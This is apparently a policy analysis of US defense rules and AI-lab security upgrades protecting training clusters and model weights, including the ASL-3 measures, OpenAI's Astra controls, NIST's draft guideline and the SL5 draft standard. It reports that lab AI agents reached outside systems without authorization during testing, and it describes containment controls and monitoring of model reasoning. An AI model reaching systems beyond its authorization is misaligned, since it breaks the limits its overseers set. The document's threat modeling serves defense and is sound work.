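Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance is for the whole industry, whether or not the department has bought a company's model, so it can address training clusters directly. Labs do not have to follow it, but the department could make parts of it a contract requirement for companies that sell to the military by adopting them in the Section 1513 framework.

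Representative Jackson of Texas proposed something similar for the fiscal 2027 act. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting insider threats, and it explicitly mentions training infrastructure. Contractors would not have to adopt any of the advice.

The department's 2026 rule on foreign ownership, by contrast, covers the whole company. An investor with a large stake in a lab, or a seat on its board, may be able to influence the research business as well as the government team. The lab can't remove that influence by putting its defense work in an enclave. But a lab with only American owners could raise no concerns under the rule and still have badly protected checkpoints.

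| Instrument | Status in November 2026 | What it reaches | What a lab must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Law, but no contract rule published so far as is known | Acquired AI and its development components; extent unsettled | Nothing yet; later, meet security standards |
| Section 6601 | Law | Advanced AI in general | Nothing; the guidance is advice |
| S. 4656 | Proposed | All models of a covered contractor, including in training | Report thefts and other incidents |
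| S. 5601 | Proposed | Security practices and access to weights and training | Report, and certify every 90 days |
| Jackson amendment | Proposed in June | Staff access and training infrastructure | Nothing; the guidance is advice |
| Foreign-ownership rule | Rule of 2026 | The whole company's ownership | Answer for foreign ownership and influence |

The texts that mention training most explicitly do not require anyone to secure it. Of the texts discussed here, only Section 1513 could force a lab to improve the defenses of its cluster, and its scope is the least certain.

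### Faster deployment and tighter security

The White House issued an executive order on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary scheme for the most advanced AI models, and a national security memorandum on June 5. The memorandum calls for quick access to the newest models and for working with companies to improve security. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* predicts that agencies will turn much of the memorandum into contract terms.

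The memorandum requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that neither a company nor an adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" the AI the agencies rely on. The simplest way to stop a company from changing a model is to put a copy on government-controlled servers that the company cannot reach, which favors a separate enclave over a wider upgrade. OpenAI's arrangement fits this requirement less well, because the company keeps control of the safeguards and continues to update them. A separate enclave does less to stop adversaries, who could modify the model during training. If agencies take the part about adversaries seriously, they will need some assurance about the security of the lab's own cluster.

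Deploying models quickly makes that assurance harder to get. In May, a House subcommittee proposed a framework for deploying AI on the department's shared platforms that aims to make models available within 30 days of public release. The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, requires this framework to work with the one under Section 1513. For comparison, ChatGPT reached the department's unclassified platform almost seven months after OpenAI announced it.

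Assessors could test a finished model within 30 days, but they would struggle to inspect the systems that produced it in the same time. The department could approve a lab's training cluster and checkpoint store in advance, check them regularly, and rely on that approval when it assesses each new model. The House text already encourages the reuse of earlier security approvals, although it does not mention training clusters. A lab that releases several models a year might find one approval of its development systems less trouble than a new inquiry into each model's origins. If the department decides that advance approval would take too long, it can meet the 30-day target by testing only the copy it receives.

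## Company-wide security upgrades at AI labs

By late 2026, Section 1513 had not yet required any lab to secure its training cluster. Labs had still tightened security there in several rounds, starting in 2024. Their stated reasons show why a lab would pay for protection that, as far as outsiders can tell, no contract requires.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, in 2023. In its original form, the policy committed the company to stricter protections once its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could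 give this kind of help, but it could no longer rule out the need for the protections.

ASL-3 covers theft as well as misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without any of the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a program of more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. These limits rely on the files being large. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

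In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound transfer speed preliminary and expected to lower them over time. But such limits do little to protect small files. Even at the slower speed, 100 megabytes of research code would take only 80 seconds to transfer out, so a lab needs other controls to protect its methods.

An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone. Anthropic also uses software allow-listing, which stops simpler kinds of malware by letting company devices run only approved programs. For the code repositories that contain weights and security systems, the company requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature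 on every change. Claude helps review routine changes so engineers don't lose much time.

Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related roles at the time, just inside the 5 to 10 percent expected under the standard. It listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as a next step, which implies that some people or systems still worked outside the new controls.

### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

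Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets at once. The standard does not cover state programs that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not make the excluded attackers much more dangerous.

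That reasoning is stronger for weapons than for theft in general. A government with its own weapons laboratories may learn little about biology from Claude, but it could still want the weights to avoid the cost of training a model or to help its hackers. The Department of Defense has good reason to worry about such attackers.

ASL-3 also covers only some insiders. It covers employees who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes anyone who has standing access or can request temporary access, presumably including many of the researchers who build the models. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these insiders too, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop them. Because RAND's SL3 covers insiders, a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

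### What the 2026 policy rewrite changed

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and for models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. But it does not commit to reaching that level alone. It has made some further commitments that depend on confidence that other relevant developers are doing the same.

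Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change. The company had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs," but it thought that stricter levels might be impossible without collective action, and it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible. It had also struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it harder to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.

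Anthropic's rewrite kept the existing controls but dropped the commitment to move to the next level regardless of what its rivals did. The company revised the policy four more times by July 8.

Anthropic's work on stronger security now depends largely on public goals, which the company describes as targets and not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists several. By January 1, 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees and AI agents. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of improvements that would harden its systems against theft of weights and tampering with training.

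Anthropic is also studying how much productivity its researchers would lose under much stricter security. In May 2026, it postponed part of this project to free people for the list of broader improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run workloads in test environments to measure the loss. It put little effort into the corresponding physical security. The roadmap gives no figure for the loss, which would help any lab decide how much of its research to isolate.

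### Moving 150 engineers

The broadest upgrade Anthropic has described began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, reports that the security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

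If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on the effort, it took about 38 engineer-years (150 × 0.25). That is a tiny fraction of the work Microsoft reports for its own company-wide program. Not all of it was security work, and Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 worked on reliability or privacy instead.

Several of the changes protect the systems where Anthropic makes and stores model weights. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program there can't simply connect to a thief's server. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company has also retired some older systems and shared services.

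Changes like these would make weights harder to steal, but Anthropic published no numbers with them. It could have cut the accounts with standing access from 1,000 to 50 or only from 1,000 to 900, and either would fit its description. Outsiders also have only the company's word that the controls work.

Anthropic gives three reasons for starting in April. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. The concern about well-resourced attackers goes beyond ASL-3, which did not cover the states most likely to target the company. Anthropic does not say whether the new measures would stop those states.

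In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without authorization during testing, and both labs then tightened their controls further. Fortune (2026) also dates the reassignment of engineers to April, so these incidents cannot have prompted Anthropic's original effort. They did show that the company had concentrated on its own systems and given less attention to tests, especially those that outside organizations run. A company-wide upgrade does not cover outside testers, so a lab that sends them unreleased models also relies on their security. Anthropic has since asked testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of security practices.

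### OpenAI's tighter access in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI began to tighten its internal security in 2024. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that to stop leaks of model weights, the company kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved internet access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and stricter rules for entering data centers.

Employees could work only on projects the company had cleared them for, a practice called information tenting. During the development of OpenAI's o1 model, for example, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Tenting resembles the compartments of a classified program, but without government clearances or citizenship rules. Thiergart considered the strict government version too damaging to productivity for AI labs, but OpenAI evidently found a milder version acceptable for at least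 some projects.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarizes accounts from people close to the company, links OpenAI's security changes to fear of corporate espionage. It reports that OpenAI sped them up after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a rival model in January 2025. According to The Decoder, however, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident. Both accounts can be true, since a rival's success could have accelerated work already under way. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was also responding to US officials' warnings about industrial espionage, particularly by China, so the government can influence a lab's security without buying anything from it.

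### The requirements for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, includes a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this threshold. OpenAI began requiring stricter controls for work on such models, including stronger protection and encryption of weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

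By then, OpenAI was already restricting its research clusters because of the summer's incidents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. Programs that run model-written code now need stronger isolation from other systems. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with standing privileges.

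Much of this work is meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but many of the same controls protect weights from human thieves. A block on outbound connections works the same way whether an AI agent or a foreign hacker is trying to send the weights out. Monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior, however, does little against a hacker who never uses the model.

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that the upgrade had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads. Monitoring alone used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covered.

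OpenAI limited the disruption by varying the requirements by type of work. Work on Astra and all cyber-related work had to meet the strictest standard, and safety research moved to the new environments first. The pause was also fairly short for the most important project. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1, when OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical.

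### Google DeepMind's published minimum

Evidence about Google DeepMind is older and more limited. Sella Nevo, who helped develop RAND's security levels, examined version 2.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). By his reading, DeepMind planned to raise security only to SL2 for models that substantially increased people's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders.

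This was Nevo's interpretation of a 2025 policy, so it is poor evidence of what DeepMind promises in late 2026. A published minimum can also understate a company's actual security. Google rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 attack, long before any AI framework called for it, and DeepMind may benefit from protections that its framework does not mention. Conversely, Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 could overstate its actual security, because a company can recommend a level it has not reached.

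### What prompted the upgrades

Most of these upgrades had more than one cause. The table sorts them by the reasons that the labs or press reports give.

| Trigger | Upgrades it helps to explain | Who gives this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of secrets | OpenAI's tighter access in 2024 and 2025; part of Anthropic's effort in April 2026 | People close to OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic's ASL-3 measures; OpenAI's requirements for Astra | The labs |
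| More AI agents at work inside the lab | Part of Anthropic's effort in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Incidents | OpenAI's research clusters; Anthropic's test and training environments | The labs |
| Customers | None identified | Nobody |
| Defense contracts | None identified | Nobody |

Capability thresholds have the clearest record, because the labs published them in advance and cited them when they acted. But a lab decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it can change the policy, a weakness that a contract might not share. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might switch off some ASL-3 measures if it found that a model did not need them.

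Customers may have more influence than the table suggests. Anthropic holds commercial certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which business customers often expect, but its ASL-3 report lists them without mentioning customer demand. Anthropic also says in the report that its security program draws on NIST 800-53, the catalog of controls that FedRAMP uses. A lab can therefore apply federal security standards to its main systems because its security engineers find them useful, even if no contract requires it.

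None of the company documents discussed here credits a defense contract with improving the security of the lab's main systems. The timing also makes defense work less likely to be the main cause, at least at Anthropic. The company began its broadest effort in April 2026, after the Department of Defense had labeled it a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors. Anthropic may have hoped to win the work back, but its stated reasons are enough to explain the effort on their own.

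The timing at OpenAI is less clear. It was tightening access when it won its 2025 defense agreement, and it set the Astra requirements while preparing for or carrying out classified work. However, the first round of tightening had begun in 2024, and OpenAI attributed the 2026 changes to the incidents and Astra's capabilities. A confidential contract term could have added pressure, but OpenAI's public explanation makes sense without one.

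### Do competition and outside harm keep security too low?

Nevo argued in 2025 that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but will still invest less in security than society needs. One reason is that other people bear much of the harm. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model to use in a future war, for instance, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. The other is that a lab that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not.

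The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a set of controls costs each of two rival labs $40 million a year and saves each an average of $60 million in losses from theft. If only one lab adopts the controls, it also loses $50 million in business to its faster rival and ends up $30 million worse off. If both adopt them, neither loses business to the other and each gains $20 million, so an agreement between them would be enough.

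Now suppose that stricter controls cost $80 million, save the lab the same $60 million and spare the public another $100 million in harm. Each lab would lose $20 million even if its rival adopted them too, although society would gain. The labs would need a subsidy, a legal requirement or a customer willing to pay for the extra security. A defense contract could provide this incentive, but only if its terms covered the systems where the lab makes its weights.

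Anthropic's policy rewrite supports Nevo's point about competition. The company concluded that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore would not promise SL4 unilaterally. Anthropic had an interest in looser commitments, but its stated reasoning closely matches Nevo's.

The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the argument. Anthropic stopped most new product features and OpenAI delayed valuable research, both without a public agreement that rivals would do the same. Nevo's description of OpenAI also no longer matches its practice. He found no concrete security commitments in its framework, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism much more likely. By August 2026, OpenAI had announced specific requirements and stopped work that did not meet them,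 and it planned to revise the framework to include such safeguards.

But the upgrades don't disprove Nevo's argument that labs would invest too little in security. The labs made them when they faced more of the potential harm themselves. A lab whose agents break into another company faces bad publicity and possible legal action, while much of the damage from a secretly stolen model could fall on other people. The interruptions were also short. Most of Anthropic's teams had finished within a few months, and OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. None of the labs claimed in its announcements that its training systems can withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state.

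Nevo proposed developing the tools for SL5 early, with government help, so that labs could adopt them quickly if they became necessary. Developing the tools takes much less time away from research than making everyone use them. Anthropic's prototype is a small, private version of the same idea. It lets the company find out, before it has to isolate its systems, which ones would take longest to change.

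## What separation means inside a training cluster

Before a lab can isolate its model development, it has to decide which machines belong inside the boundary. This is harder in a training cluster than in an office, where most computers can work alone. Thousands of machines in a cluster work on the same calculation at once and share storage, login systems and administrators.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the main threats to such clusters and recommends basic defenses. It is the first public draft of NIST guideline SP 800-239, released on July 27. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, had already compared widely used security standards with the needs of a cluster that one company owns and uses to train frontier models (*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026). Those standards included SP 800-171, the basis for CMMC Level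 2. FAI concluded that the standards were not written with AI training in mind, although many of their controls still apply.

### The parts of a cluster

Most machines in a cluster are servers that hold accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. During training, each accelerator works on its share of the problem and then combines its results with the others' before the next step. Engineers call this traffic between machines "east-west" and traffic into or out of the data center "north-south." To speed up the exchange, clusters use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system.

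The servers share a storage system for training data and checkpoints. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails every day and sometimes every hour, and one failed server can halt a training run that takes weeks. The cluster saves checkpoints often so it can resume the run. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as FAI notes, so an account that can restart a training run can usually read the weights too.

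A scheduler assigns jobs to servers, so it must be able to start programs across the cluster. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even if its operating system has failed. Researchers and AI agents connect through login points, and data transfer nodes bring in large datasets.

### Why an office boundary fits badly

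An office network usually has a few connections to the internet, where a firewall can inspect the traffic. The computers inside exchange relatively little data, so the company can also put firewalls between departments.

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each able to send 400 gigabits per second to the others, would carry 4,000 terabits per second at peak. If one firewall could inspect one terabit per second, the lab would need 4,000 firewalls to inspect all of that traffic. Each would also add a delay, and because the accelerators wait for one another, a delay on one link can slow the whole run. If the same cluster had a connection to the outside that carried 100 gigabits per second, a single firewall could easily inspect all the traffic on that connection.

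FAI found that accelerator networks lack the inspection and enforcement points that existing standards rely on. Security software on the servers can't fully replace them, because direct memory transfers bypass the operating system it runs on.

The outer boundary still helps against theft, since a lab can apply transfer limits like Anthropic's there. But a firewall at the edge does little to stop an intruder already inside from moving between servers, poisoning training data or altering a checkpoint. None of these attacks requires a large transfer to the outside.

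Responding to an attack is also more expensive in a training cluster than in an office, where the security team can disconnect a suspicious laptop and let everyone else keep working. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, shutting down the invented cluster for a day would waste $480,000 of computing time (10,000 × $2 × 24). FAI warns that such losses complicate decisions about containing an attack, and a lab might be tempted to keep a run going while it investigates.

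### How one administrator's account can reach every server

The management systems are the easiest way for an attack to spread. If the invented cluster has eight accelerators per server, its administrators look after 1,250 servers. An attacker who steals the right administrator's credentials could connect to the management network and tell the controllers to replace the firmware, the low-level software that starts each machine, with an altered version. Because firmware runs before the operating system, the altered version can bypass many of the operating system's defenses. It can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks.

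Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. FAI calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier," because an attack on them can spread across the cluster. An attacker who controlled the scheduler might not need to alter the firmware, because they could start an ordinary-looking job with permission to read the checkpoints.

It is hard to build a government enclave inside an existing cluster. Suppose a lab sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 accelerators for government work but keeps the same scheduler, administrators and management network for all of them. An attacker who takes over those shared systems can reach both parts. To separate them, the lab would need a second set of management systems and probably separate storage.

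The lab would also lose some flexibility. If the government work kept its 1,000 accelerators busy only 40 percent of the time, the idle capacity would cost about $10.5 million a year (600 accelerators × $2 per hour × 8,760 hours). The lab could lend the idle machines to its commercial researchers, but it would have to wipe them first. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an accelerator's memory can retain sensitive data from the previous job if nobody clears it.

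FAI recommends treating the management systems as "Tier-0," the most sensitive category of network. It suggests hardening access to them, isolating them from other networks, monitoring them where possible and carefully vetting firmware suppliers. These measures should take little time away from research. If 30 people administer the cluster at the hypothetical 2,000-researcher lab, stricter logins for those 30 would protect every server and barely affect anyone else.

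A lab that rents its cluster may not control these systems, because the data-center operator runs them. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which model owners want to protect their weights, users want to keep their data private, and operators worry that customers will run malicious code. One possible remedy is confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware so that even the operator can't read it. Their draft gives no figure for how much this would slow a large training run, which a lab would need to know to compare confidential computing with owning the cluster.

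### The four zones in NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, adapted from NIST's earlier guidance on scientific supercomputers. The last column of the table sorts the draft's protections by how much of a lab they must cover, based on which systems the machines share. The draft itself does not sort them this way.

| Zone | What it contains | Main protections | How much they must cover |
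|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login points, data transfer nodes and the gateway that receives requests for models | Authentication, logs of requests, and transfer limits at some high-security sites | Every entrance, though the tightest limits could apply only to those that lead to weights |
| Computing | Accelerators, their servers and the fast network | Hardware checks on startup software; confidential computing | Startup checks on every server; confidential computing for selected jobs |
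| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints and finished models | Security categories for data and models; records of access and versions | Records for the whole store; the strictest access rules only for weights |
| Management | The scheduler, identity systems and monitoring tools | Logging, compliance checks and detection of unusual activity | The whole cluster |

The storage zone is the most promising place for a strict control that affects few people. Guo and Tomlinson explain that object storage, a common way to store huge amounts of data, supports only two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. A lab can record each request for a checkpoint and refuse those that don't come from an approved job, whereas it can't inspect every exchange between accelerators. These checks would also catch a researcher copying weights to a laptop, if the request came through the storage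 system.

The draft also recommends that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into production. A lab could require this approval only for releases, since researchers produce many checkpoints that they never release, but the approval would not protect those checkpoints.

Guo and Tomlinson favor zero trust in all four zones, which means continually checking every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. They write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component. This is probably too optimistic for a training cluster. A compromised scheduler would already have authority over the other machines, and FAI's finding about missing enforcement points suggests that many transfers between accelerators would go unchecked.

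Some risks lie outside the four zones. The draft leaves buildings, power, cooling, and operations staff and suppliers to a related project. It does warn that when a training run spans several data centers, an attacker could intercept traffic on the links between them. The lab would have to protect every site and connection, since each site handles part of the same model.

Guo and Tomlinson also write that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own. ETSI, a European standards organization, had published a specification for AI computing platforms by early June. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification bans remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and calls for isolation between users who share accelerators. It is too new to be an established standard, but it gives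 labs a starting point.

### Following one fine-tuning experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new set of programming exercises improves a model. She fine-tunes a checkpoint by training it further on the exercises, then compares the result with the original. The lab has drawn a strict boundary around the accelerators, the checkpoint store and the management systems, and her own computer is outside it.

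| Step | What crosses the boundary | What a strict boundary would interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in and submit the job | Commands and settings, going in | She needs a separate login or a virtual desktop |
| Bring in code and software libraries | Software, going in | Each new version waits for a security check |
| Add the exercises | Training data, going in | The transfer waits for a scan and perhaps an approval |
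| Load the checkpoint and train | Nothing | Nothing |
| Save new checkpoints | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test both models | Nothing, unless the test relies on an outside tool | The lab must copy the tool inside or approve the connection |
| Read the results | Scores, logs and sample answers, going out | The comparison waits until someone checks the files |

The experiment crosses the boundary at least four times, or five if the test uses an outside tool. The last crossing is the most disruptive because the researcher repeats it whenever she changes a setting. If she ran eight experiments a day and a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each set of results, she would wait two hours a day. An AI agent running 200 experiments a day would need 50 hours of review every day, so having a person approve every result is impractical.

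A limit on size would be much faster. A table of test scores might take up 10 kilobytes, while a checkpoint might take up a terabyte, 100 million times as much. The lab could let small result files out automatically and require approval for anything larger. The agent's 200 results would add up to two megabytes a day, and at that rate a thief would need more than 1,300 years to copy the checkpoint. The limit would not protect the lab's methods. According to RAND, a person could pick up some of them just by seeing a screen.

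If the lab enclosed only the checkpoint store, every training run would cross the boundary whenever it loaded or saved a checkpoint. Keeping the store and the accelerators inside the same boundary avoids this, and the SL5 draft standard's Weight Enclave similarly groups the systems with direct access to weights. But a large shared enclosure leaves many machines exposed to one another, so the lab still has to secure the management systems and limit what each job can read.

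Strict separation is easier where the work changes less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites that only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these sites for uses such as national security and emergency response, and acknowledges that the constraints limit their general use. In the fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, the researcher changes the code, the data and the model. A lab could probably isolate the servers that run a government model long before it could isolate its research as strictly.

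AI agents make the inside of the boundary harder to trust. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), NIST and two other federal agencies published voluntary practices in October for agents in training and testing. These include giving agents as little access as possible and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway.

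### A longer checklist and a framework without a public text

In the interim, FAI advises starting from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog and adapting it to accelerator networks and management systems. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on August 25, has since adapted the same catalog for one of RAND's own security levels. It sets out 262 controls to protect weights against organized criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible.

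RAND designed the controls so that a lab could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months, or roughly 22 to 44 a month. That schedule is demanding, but many of the controls presumably overlap with what labs such as Anthropic already do. RAND's numbered list gives an assessor specific items to check, whereas the NIST draft describes threats and general remedies.

Much less is public about the framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. NIST (2026) listed a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" in the agenda for a July 22 workshop, given by Bennett Tomlinson, who works at the center and co-wrote the draft guideline. The framework might cover the buildings, suppliers and staff that the draft leaves out, but the title alone doesn't confirm this. By October, the center had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards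 for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The Department of Defense's supercomputing program helped organize the July workshop, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), and Section 1513 requires the department to draw on NIST publications where feasible. But companies don't have to follow the NIST draft, RAND's controls or FAI's advice unless a contract or rule adopts them.

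The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracting rules and FedRAMP already require NIST's SP 800-53, and it thinks the final version of the new guideline could also enter contracts. The draft's legal terms suit a lab's own clusters better than classified networks, because NIST guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve. The guideline could therefore cover the cluster that trained a model but not a classified copy of that model.

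## The SL5 draft standard: an enclave around the weights

NIST's draft guideline lets each lab decide how far to isolate its model development systems. The SL5 draft standard would put nearly all of them inside one enclave, which a lab could build even if it had no government customers. This enclave would hold the training cluster, the checkpoints and much of the research environment, whereas a government enclave holds a finished copy of a model.

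### Who wrote the draft, and against whom

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began a year earlier. About 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data-center companies take part in its technical work. The acknowledgments list Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and three of his colleagues; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Vijay Bolina, who used to run security at Google DeepMind; and Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who sat on the board that investigated Microsoft. Being listed doesn't necessarily mean they endorse the draft, nor does it commit any lab to adopting it, but people who run security at the labs evidently had a chance to object to ideas they thought unworkable.

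The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attackers can take years and spend up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use infrastructure and access that their state has built over decades. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard explicitly excludes such attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. However, a successful theft might well stay secret.

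The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is far too short to construct a secure building or design a chip, so the draft covers only the preparations that take years and leaves most other controls to later versions. It is written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, so a lab would have to protect its commercial weights more strictly than the Defense Department requires for Secret data in the cloud.

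The draft is intended mainly for a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. At that point, the draft argues, a model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the company and less from answering customers. The rules would also push a lab toward internal use. They apply to "covered models," which pass capability thresholds set by the lab itself, and they forbid any connection between the network that holds those models and the outside world. Read literally, this rules out selling online access to a covered model, so a lab would have a strong commercial reason to set its thresholds high or to declare a model covered only after months of sales. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether labs could keep running models for users at all under SL5.

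### Two boundaries, one inside the other

The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. The network can span several data centers and offices, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. City offices matter because, as Thiergart put it, none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Each encrypted link between sites needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

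This network contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated zones that hold every system with direct access to a covered model's weights. These systems train, run or fine-tune the model, or examine its internal calculations, which is called mechanistic interpretability research. Each Weight Enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect one to another. The machines inside run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't open a coding session there to experiment.

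They can do that in the rest of the SL5 Network, where the draft allows quick prototypes without full human review. This division is the draft's main concession to productivity, since it lets the lab apply the strictest rules to only a few kinds of work while the air gap protects everything else.

The Weight Enclave resembles the small enclaves that defense contractors build for CUI, except that a lab can shrink it only by giving fewer machines access to the weights.

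The design protects methods less well than weights. The draft counts research and software as assets to protect, and the air gap keeps outside hackers away from them. But many more people can read the research code than reach the weights, and Thiergart noted that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines long. She also mentioned a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND has defined a separate five-level scale for protecting such knowledge.

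### Secure rooms and five grades of staff

Every computer connected to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a space built to a subset of ICD 705, the directive that sets the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and the rooms have no cameras, microphones or video calls.

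Some of the rules address the faint radio waves that electronic equipment gives off, from which a skilled spy can extract information. The draft requires shielding around the whole zone. Machines that process covered models must also sit in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of the zone must run through protected conduit even if the data is encrypted, which ordinary secure rooms don't require.

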